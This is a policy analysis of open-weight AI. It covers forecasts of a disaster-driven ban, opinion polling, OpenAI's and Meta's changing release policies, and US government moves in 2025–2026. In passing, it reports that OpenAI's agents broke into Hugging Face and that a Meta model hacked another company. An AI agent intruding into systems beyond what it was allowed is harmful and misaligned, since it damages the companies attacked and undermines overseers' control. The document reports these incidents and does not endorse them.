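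He also gave what he considered the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attack at all between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, and the interval lasts *T* years, then

chance of no warning attack = exp(−*λT*)

Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubles every four months, *T* is three years. With one attack every two years on average, *λ* is 0.5, and the chance of no warning is about 22%. If effectiveness doubles every two months, the chance rises to 47%. Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. At one attack a year and a four-month doubling time, the chance falls from 22% to 5%. He added that hacking alone would probably get people's attention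 first. These rates are invented, but they show that his argument depends heavily on the doubling time and the attack rate, and nobody knows either. It also requires investigators to find out that the attacker used an open model.

None of the four incidents led to the restriction Alexander predicts. Three of them hardly test his prediction, because the LLaMA leak and the military use of Llama caused no proven serious harm, and closed models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The sexual images are a harder case for him, because they caused serious harm and open weights contributed to it, yet Congress acted against the images and did not restrict the models. Alexander could answer that he meant a sudden disaster, not a steady accumulation of victims.

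Alexander's historical examples are also selective. September 11 supports his argument, since it changed aviation security around the world. Covid is weaker evidence. DeLeo and his co-authors found in 2021 that it did not fit the standard definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. They also found that governments had not yet learned much from it for the next pandemic. Alexander does not discuss school shootings, which may be the closer comparison, because open weights, like guns, have committed and organised defenders. He thinks this coalition is strong enough to defeat any early campaign for a ban. It responded within days of the Hugging Face breach, so it might also survive an incident that open weights did cause.

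The prediction is hard to refute unless "serious" is defined, because any incident that doesn't lead to a ban can count as not serious enough. A testable version might be that the United States will restrict the publication of some weights within two years of an attack that investigators trace to an open-weight model and that kills someone or costs at least $1 billion. Alexander also allowed that defenders might prevent even a small disaster, though he wrote that this would shock him.

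### Measuring an event's effect on opinion

To see whether an incident changed public opinion, a pollster needs to have asked the same question before it happened. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes an automated survey that has asked the same question every day since 18 April 2024. Each day, 11 new American adults rate how far they agree with "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. The system picks them at random from about 90,000 people on the survey platform Prolific, who are not a perfectly representative sample of the country.

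By 31 May 2026 the survey had 8,551 respondents. Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30, so opinion was less favourable but still leaned towards support. Jones also fitted two connected straight lines to the data, with the meeting date chosen to give the best fit. In this fit, support rose by about 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 a year.

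The estimated turning point of 18 April 2025 is too imprecise to link to a single event. Its standard error is 19 days, so the 95% range runs from about 12 March to 25 May, and a great deal happened in AI in those ten weeks. The estimate also comes from fitting two straight lines that meet at a corner, which gives a single date even if opinion turned gradually.

Eleven people a day is enough to follow a slow trend but too few to detect most sudden changes. The standard deviation of the answers, *s*, is about 1.64, judging by the interval that Jones reports for the difference between men and women. To stand out from sampling noise at the 95% level, a change between two periods with *n* respondents each must exceed

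*d* = 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With 30 days on each side of an event, *n* is 330 and *d* is 0.25 points. With one week on each side, *n* is 77 and *d* is about 0.52, almost as much as support fell over the whole two years. By the same reasoning, Jones's interval of about ±0.05 for each 30-day average looks too narrow, and ±0.18 would be closer. To detect a change of 0.2 points within a week, the survey would need about 74 people a day, which would cost roughly $30 at its current rates.

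A change after an incident may be too large for chance and still have another cause. Suppose support averages 0.30 in the 30 days before an incident and 0.02 in the 30 days after. The fall of 0.28 exceeds the threshold. But support was already falling by 0.98 points a year, or 0.08 every 30 days, so only 0.20 of the fall could be due to the incident, which is below the threshold.

Correcting for the trend doesn't remove the effect of other events in the same weeks. The breach, the release of Kimi K3 and the companies' letter all came in July 2026, and Artzi gives both the breach and the progress of Chinese models as the reasons the debate had become so urgent. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the combined effect of these events to whichever one the researcher had chosen.

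A researcher could compare people who had heard of the breach with people who had not. This helps if the two groups' opinions had been moving in parallel beforehand, but people who follow AI news probably differ from others in many ways. A pollster can avoid this problem with an experiment, describing the breach to a random half of the respondents and then asking everyone the same question. Any difference between the halves must then come from the description or from chance. However, this measures the effect of reading a few sentences about the breach, which may be quite different from the effect of weeks of news coverage.

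Jones's published results end six weeks before the breach. The survey is still running and its data are public, so anyone can extend the analysis to July. But the survey asks about developing AI in general. Someone who became more worried about AI because of the breach might have concluded that OpenAI should keep its models locked up, or that everyone should have a model like GLM-5.2 for defence. The survey would need a second question, about open weights, to detect either reaction.

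### What separated the incidents that changed policy

DeLeo and his co-authors report that an event has more influence when it is sudden or severe, and that its influence also depends on how people frame the problem and which institutions deal with it. They also report that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that repeated experience of a problem does so more often. The four AI incidents fit the pattern of repeated experience better than that of a single influential event.

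| Incident | Sudden | Serious harm already done | Open weights the cause | Remedy ready and widely accepted | New US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak | Yes | No | Partly | No | None |
| Sexual images | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | On images, not weights |
| Military use of Llama | Yes | Not shown | Yes | No | None |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Yes, to one company | No | No | None by early December 2026 |

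The incident that led to a law had many identifiable victims and kept recurring. Its remedy placed almost no burden on model developers, whereas restricting open weights would hurt companies and researchers who are quick to organise.

Political will may be less of an obstacle in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote (cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). However, Congress had not decided how to act on AI, and those voters may have been thinking of local data centres rather than AI itself.

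There are only four cases, and only one of them led to a law. That case differed from the other three in its victims, its repetition and the lack of opposition, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Alexander's prediction is about a sudden, deadly incident that clearly results from open weights, and none has happened so far.

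## Why OpenAI and Meta reversed their release policies

OpenAI and Meta both changed their policies on open models, though no disaster forced them to. OpenAI began by promising to share its research, kept its best models closed from 2020, and published the weights of a weaker model in 2025. Meta released the weights of its leading models from 2023, launched a closed model in April 2026, and returned to open weights four months later. Both companies cited safety or the public good for most of these moves, but their commercial positions were also changing.

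### OpenAI from its founding to GPT-3

In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit with no need to generate a financial return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It had no product to sell, and its donors had committed $1 billion. In 2016 it told the US tax authority that sharing research was "central to the mission" and that it would release its software under open-source licences, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

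The founders had reservations from the start. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the founding statement on the day it appeared, and in that copy the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote the email saying he expected OpenAI to become less open. He was replying to an article about a hard takeoff, the danger that Scott Alexander had described a few weeks earlier. As VentureBeat quotes the email, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was therefore already benefiting from openness in its first weeks.

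By early 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, according to OpenAI (2024). The non-profit has raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion announced. The founders and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to stress the need for money and his agreement to a for-profit company.

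OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it would need "substantial resources" and that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but it did not connect the two. It also dropped a line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities from its tax filing for that year, according to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI reversed its policy in June 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API without releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, few small companies could have afforded to run the models, and an API would let it cut off people who misused the technology. The second is a good reason to offer an API but a poor reason to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. OpenAI (2024) repeated only the first and third reasons when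 it described this history to the US Commerce Department.

### "We were wrong"

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or the details of its training data. It had not published the weights of a leading language model since GPT-2, and now it also stopped describing how it had built one. In its technical report, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons.

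Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake. "Flat out, we were wrong," he said, arguing that open-sourcing makes no sense if AI will eventually be extremely powerful. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He told Fortune that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment", in which OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*).

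In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (April 2023), an interviewer asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had changed its release policy for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. He replied that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, but that one day they would be.

Sutskever gave a commercial reason for closing the current model and raised safety as a forecast about later ones, so quoting only "we were wrong" makes safety look like the reason for the reversal. By then Microsoft was backing OpenAI heavily, and Musk put the company's value at about $30 billion. Mollman mentions another possible motive. Copyright owners were suing AI companies, and OpenAI may not have wanted to reveal what it had trained on. That could explain secrecy about data, but it has little to do with the weights.

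OpenAI later obtained evidence that closed access had the safety benefit it had claimed. With Microsoft, it detected state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. But OpenAI had already decided to close its models by then, so this evidence can't have caused the decision.

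### "The wrong side of history"

At the end of January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit. Asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing research, he said he personally thought the company had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, Fortune (2025) reported. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that this was not the company's highest priority. He also said he expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to The Decoder.

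By April OpenAI had announced plans for an open model, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave a more practical reason. He said that start-ups and developers wanted to train models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI added a political argument when it released gpt-oss in August. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) called AI models "a form of soft power" and presented the release as a way to get other countries to build on American technology. It noted that the White House had just endorsed open weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) said that the company's misuse tests had also informed the decision.

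OpenAI was in a strong position by then. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to VentureBeat (2025), and the company was about to launch the closed GPT-5. The larger gpt-oss model roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, on core reasoning tests. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports analyst Dylan Patel's view that OpenAI deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that rivals would learn nothing about its best models. Goldman calls the release a clear response to open competitors.

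OpenAI's change in policy was much narrower than Altman's remark about history. The company started publishing a second line of models and kept selling access to the first.

### Meta's three changes of direction

Meta had meant to limit LLaMA to approved researchers, but in July 2023, a few months after the model leaked, it released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*).

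Mark Zuckerberg made his fullest case for this policy in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that Meta should not have to depend on a competitor's closed model, that outside developers would improve Llama, and that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also explained that giving models away cost Meta little revenue because its business, unlike OpenAI's, did not depend on selling access to them.

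A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. His letter of 30 July 2025, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, said that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

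Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* says that the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 forced a change of strategy, which is a different reason from the one Zuckerberg gave. Meta had responded to Llama 4's reception by forming a costly new superintelligence team.

On 10 August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). It runs on a personal computer with one graphics card. Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's most advanced model, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*.

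Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, warning against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies, institutions or governments. Meta was struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). Its shares had fallen about 10% that year, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Chinese developers were leading in open weights and that businesses were looking for cheaper models.

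Zuckerberg also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". A company that is behind has more to gain from that principle than the company it learns from. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

### How a company profits from a free model

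Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, carmakers sell more cars. A company therefore gains when a complement to its product gets cheaper, even if somebody else was making money from that complement.

Meta makes its money from advertising and uses AI to help run the apps that show the ads. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that Llama undercut Meta's closed rivals "at no cost to its ad-based business". The editorial also explains that Nvidia has an interest in open models because many small developers need chips in more places than a few closed laboratories do. Cloud companies have a similar interest, because they charge for computing time whoever made the model. Microsoft and Amazon both offered gpt-oss to customers at launch, and Microsoft, as a backer of OpenAI, also gains when OpenAI's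 closed models sell.

Some of the gain goes to competitors, since a free model also makes AI cheap for Meta's rivals in advertising. Other benefits are easier to keep. In its 2024 comments to the Commerce Department, OpenAI wrote that companies open their models to help their brand, to recruit, and to attract developers who build on their technology.

Whether to publish then depends on what the company would lose. Let *M* be its yearly profit from selling access to the model, *s* the share of that profit it would lose by publishing the weights, and *B* the yearly gain to the rest of its business. Publishing pays if

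*B* > *s* × *M*

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Company and model | *M* | *s* | Loss | *B* | Does publishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, best model | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 100 | No |
| Follower, weaker model | 50 | 60% | 30 | 100 | Yes |
| Leader, model that open rivals already match | 200 | 10% | 20 | 100 | Yes |

The leader and the follower gain the same amount from openness but choose differently because the leader has far more sales to lose. In the last row, *s* is small because customers who want a free model of that quality can already download one. A release like R1 can therefore change what is profitable for OpenAI without changing anyone's opinion of the risks.

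GPT-5 fits the first row, Llama 2 the second and gpt-oss the third. Muse Spark is a problem for this account because Meta closed it while still behind its competitors. Perhaps Meta expected its expensive new team to take the lead, or planned to sell access, in which case the *M* it had in mind was much larger than its current sales. That is plausible, but almost any decision can be explained afterward by assuming the company had the right expectations.

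### What each explanation predicts

If release policy depends on new evidence of risk, a company should restrict its models after tests or misuse reveal a danger and relax after reassuring results, regardless of what it sells. If policy depends on commercial position, the company should withhold what customers pay for and give away the rest. If the company is responding to pressure from rivals, it should change its policy soon after a competitor's move. It would become more secretive if it were worried about imitators, and publish if it were losing developers to a free model.

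| Change | New evidence of risk | Commercial position | Pressure from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3, 2020 | Poor fit: it had seen little misuse of GPT-2 | Good fit: first product, large need for money | Little sign of it: GPT-3 was well ahead |
| OpenAI stops describing its models, 2023 | Poor fit: Sutskever expected safety to matter later | Good fit | Good fit: it feared imitation |
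| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, 2025 | Partial fit: the tests were reassuring | Good fit: its best models stayed closed | Good fit: it followed R1 |
| Meta publishes Llama 2, 2023 | Partial fit: the leak had done little proven harm | Good fit: few sales to lose | Good fit: OpenAI was ahead |
| Meta closes Muse Spark, 2026 | Partial fit: Zuckerberg had warned of risks | Unclear | Poor fit: open Chinese models were gaining |
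| Meta publishes Muse Glimmer, 2026 | Poor fit: it followed several hacking incidents | Good fit: a small model | Good fit: China led in open weights |

Of the explanations compared here, evidence of risk explains the reversals least well, though it explains the GPT-2 decision better. In 2019 OpenAI had no API to protect, yet it withheld GPT-2 until it had looked for misuse and found little. A year later it had a product to sell, and it did not publish GPT-3 despite that reassuring experience. GPT-3 was also much more capable, so the lack of misuse of GPT-2 was only weak reassurance about it, and the product may not have been what made the difference.

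In comments to the Commerce Department in 2024, OpenAI wrote that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky", and cited its own study finding that GPT-4 added no significant risk of biological attacks. It still kept GPT-4's weights closed. The case of the state-backed hackers gave it some safety reason to do so, but OpenAI itself had judged the danger to be modest, so commercial interest probably explains much of the decision.

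In August 2026, days after a Meta model had hacked another company, Zuckerberg promised to publish a more advanced version of Muse Spark. If Meta had closed Muse Spark because of the risks he described in 2025, it should have kept the more advanced version closed too. As a safeguard, he announced that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

His decision can reasonably be defended on the grounds that Kimi K3, which appeared in July, had reduced the marginal risk of another open model. But Kimi K3 had also left Meta with fewer sales to lose and more reason to compete for developers. A strong open release by a rival lowers both the marginal risk and the commercial cost of openness, so all three explanations predict that other companies will follow, and Meta's decision is consistent with each of them. The same problem affects gpt-oss, because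 R1 might have prompted its release even if worse results in OpenAI's tests could have stopped it.

### Interest or persuasion

Companies can believe the reasons they give and still profit from them. The more likely a company is to give a reason even if it doesn't believe it, the less we can learn about its beliefs from that reason.

Sutskever's remarks about competition deserve more weight than OpenAI's usual statements about safety, or Zuckerberg's about the concentration of power, because companies have an incentive to give flattering reasons even when those aren't the main ones. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company closed a model mainly for safety or mainly for profit. If 90% of companies that acted for safety would mention safety, and 60% of those that acted for profit would too, hearing the safety reason raises the probability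 that it is the main one only from 50% to 60%. If 10% of the companies that acted for safety and 50% of those that acted for profit would say that competition was the main reason, hearing this raises the probability of the profit motive from 50% to 83%.

Persuasion also doesn't explain the timing well. OpenAI's policy changed from sharing its research to hiding it between 2016 and 2023, though Sutskever's view hardly changed. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, with some care about what to release. He could have used that sentence to defend either Muse Spark or Muse Glimmer.

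A company can also change its policy without anyone in it changing their mind. Altman admitted that his colleagues disagreed about open source, and if those who favoured it gained influence after R1, that alone would have shifted OpenAI's policy. Outsiders see only the decision unless internal records are published. Musk's lawsuit led OpenAI to publish some of its early emails, which is why so much is known about 2016. Outsiders could tell from comparable records of the GPT-3 decision, or of Meta's discussions after Llama 4, which argument persuaded the people who made those decisions.

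## How governments changed course on open weights

Governments were changing their policies on open weights while OpenAI and Meta were choosing their own. In 2023 the US government worried that downloadable models would give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. By mid-2025 it was encouraging American companies to publish such models, and by late 2026 its officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones. It never forbade an American developer to publish weights during this period.

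### Washington decides to wait, 2023–2024

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 addressed powerful models with "widely available" weights. Biden acknowledged that publishing weights could greatly help innovation but carried serious security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He was concerned with models that could evade human control, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had needed, had to report test results to the government and explain how they protected the weights. Biden's only order on publishing weights was for a consultation and a report within 270 days.

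The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation, in which most of the 332 comments favoured open models. In its report of 30 July 2024, it advised against restricting the weights of models then available because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if a model showed them. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that the Stanford-led research on marginal risk had reached a compatible conclusion.

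Monitoring can lead to a restriction only if somebody decides which findings would justify one. The NTIA postponed most of those decisions, and the administration that had asked for its advice left office within six months.

California came closer to a binding rule. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that such a model did not cause or enable a catastrophe, such as an attack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage, and to have a way to shut the model down. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, since developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. But the developer would still have been responsible for many modified versions, and supporters of open models objected that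 no one can guarantee how strangers will use a model's weights.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The veto removed an obstacle to open weights, but Newsom didn't argue for them.

### An export rule that spared published weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most foreign countries. The rule exempted published weights. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and American export law generally doesn't cover information that anyone can already obtain.

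Under the exemption, a company could have published its weights for the entire world without a licence, even though it might have needed one to send the same weights to a single customer in, say, Brazil. The same difference between closed and published models appeared in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's licensing demand led Anthropic to switch off two closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule was bureaucratic and damaged relations with countries that faced limits on the chips they could buy. The withdrawal did not change the restrictions on published weights, because the rule had never covered them.

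### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Trump rescinded Biden's order within hours, but his party had promised the repeal the summer before, so R1 cannot have caused it. Some of the new administration's sympathy for open models also predated R1. Vice President J. D. Vance had argued as a senator in 2024 that open source was the answer to political bias in the big companies' models.

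R1 gave them a new argument, that if American companies kept their models closed, others might build on DeepSeek's instead. Before R1, the main worry about China had been that its companies and army would use American models, as the researchers who adapted Llama had done. R1 showed that a Chinese company could publish a reasoning model close to the best American ones, and that developers everywhere would adopt it. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

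Some politicians drew the opposite conclusion. Before the end of January, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Critics pointed out that the bill could have made downloading R1 a crime. Other members of Congress proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The AI Action Plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, but promised a "supportive environment" for open models, including easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It argued that open models could become global standards, which gave them "geostrategic value", and that America therefore needed leading open models built on American values. It also called for the government to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party messaging.

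R1 probably changed the administration's reasons for supporting open weights more than it changed the direction of policy, since the administration's leading figures already disliked AI regulation. The reasons mattered later, because an administration that supported open weights mainly to compete with China had no need to support Chinese open models.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban, 16–23 July 2026

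Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It soon topped one public leaderboard, and evaluators placed it near Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, according to ComplexDiscovery. Shares in American AI companies fell. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, so nobody could download the model during the first eleven days of the dispute that its launch had started.

By 20 July, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models, judging by the dates in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The ban seems to have been meant to stop American companies from using the models, and it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing them.

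On 21 July a Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, denied accusations that K3 was made by distillation and credited the model's own architecture. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The official accusation followed on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He described a covert, industrial-scale operation and separately alleged that Moonshot had gained access to export-restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, were "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments entirely unfounded.

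Several AI researchers doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 on that scale in the short time between its public launch and K3's completion. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off for part of June, which would have left even less time. But a short window doesn't rule out a smaller operation, or one that used earlier Claude models. Outsiders don't have the records that could settle the question, such as who used Anthropic's API, who paid for the accounts, and what Moonshot trained on.

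The sanctions Bessent mentioned could have barred Americans from doing business with Moonshot. The other punishment he mentioned, an Entity List designation, mainly restricts what others may export to the company, such as chips, so Americans could probably have kept using K3.

Nearly 200 start-ups quickly organised to oppose a ban. On 22 July they wrote to Trump and his officials as the Little Tech Association, arguing that a ban would raise costs for small companies and strengthen a few dominant American suppliers.

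### The letter of 24 July

The larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on Friday 24 July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, devoted his first post on X to it, and the press often called it his letter, though Willison credits Microsoft with organising it. Huang resigned on 12 November, as Nvidia announced, but the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to *NVIDIA-Aktie nach Achterbahnfahrt an der NASDAQ*.

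The letter is about China, though it doesn't mention the country. Its signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also asked for wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They considered distillation a common training technique that the law should not restrict, but wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against using it to copy closed models unlawfully.

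Press reports differ on the number of signatories, from 25 to more than 270, and on whether Amazon signed. Dated copies and counts show that the list was growing and that Amazon joined late.

| Date | Signatories | OpenAI and Google | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | No | No | No |
| 28 July | 77 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 August | 235 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Yes | Yes | No |

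The first row comes from the original copy of the letter, which Nvidia hosts, the second from ComplexDiscovery's reading of the version Nvidia hosted on 28 July, and the third from Willison, who mentions Amazon by name. The last figure comes from Microsoft's page, which also lists Amazon. So Amazon signed between 28 July and 2 August. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land wrote that 77 organisations had signed on 24 July, but that combines the letter's date with a later count. By 25 November, Microsoft had not updated its figure, and Anthropic was still not listed.

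Most signatories stood to gain from open weights, including the venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups that cannot afford the best closed models. It is harder to explain this way why OpenAI and Google signed, because they earn much more from closed models. But both also publish smaller open ones, and the letter contained no request for them to change anything. Sam Altman said he wanted the United States to win with both open and proprietary models.

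### Amodei's reply

By the weekend Anthropic was the only leading American developer of closed models that had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied on Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban and explained why he thought one would achieve little.

He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. The worst case might be a model trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services. He also fears that people will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may add to this risk, but that banning American businesses from using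 them would not help, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

He proposed three other measures. The United States should stop China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, including through smuggling. It should act against large-scale distillation, which in his view lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests. Such tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought it might, at least in tests for biological weapons, because it has an interest in preventing them too.

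Amodei's reply and the letter overlap more than the coverage suggested. He and the signatories agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, and they agreed on targeted measures on distillation. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and whether the government should test a model before anyone may publish it.

K3 complicated the case for Amodei's first measure. He argued that China cannot build more powerful models than America without American chips. K3 doesn't refute him, because it did not overtake the best American models. If Kratsios was right about the chips and the distillation, K3 got so close because Moonshot got around the controls. If Moonshot was telling the truth, Chinese developers can nearly match the frontier by their own methods, and chip controls delay them less than Amodei hopes.

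His measures would also help Anthropic, because Moonshot allegedly copied its model and mandatory testing would most burden developers who give their models away. But his argument against a ban doesn't depend on his motives, and a ban would have helped Anthropic's business more than what he proposed.

### Open models stay out of federal testing

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. Agencies would first use classified tests to decide which models qualified. The order did not cover how the programme should treat open weights.

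At a closed White House meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models. Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI attended, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters report. The administration did not publish the rules, so the decision is known only through people familiar with the meeting, whose accounts differ. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese models would be exempt, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported an exemption for American models. The Reuters report describes an exemption for open-weight models in general, which is consistent with both. Officials also told companies that they might include open models later.

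Exempting Chinese models changed little, because a voluntary programme could not have made Moonshot hand over a model early, but Meta or Nvidia might well have taken part, so exempting American models mattered more. The government can still download and test any model without permission once its weights are published, as CAISI did with K3 and later GLM-5.3. But it gave up the chance to find a danger while the developer could still hold the model back.

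The administration did not publish its reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that day that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Washington in less than two months. Either could explain the decision, as could the industry's letter, which had passed 270 signatories the day before.

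It was a setback for Amodei. On the same day, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing of only the most advanced American models. They warned against subjecting American systems to unpredictable restrictions while Chinese ones look cheaper and easier to get.

### Promotion at home, pressure on Chinese models

On 1 September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. The bill is meant to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It would require the government to make regular public announcements about any risks of using models from "foreign adversary" countries. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress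 meets in January 2027.

Many people in Washington now treated the lack of good American open models as the main problem. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wanted the government to make safer open models a national priority rather than leave the field to China. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed giving the leading laboratories the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk assessment.

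The institute admits that these models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratories' best work. It thinks all of this is possible only within a narrow range. The lag between open and closed models shows how narrow that range is. If the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a laboratory that publishes a model's weights six months after launch will usually be offering a weaker model than China already gives away.

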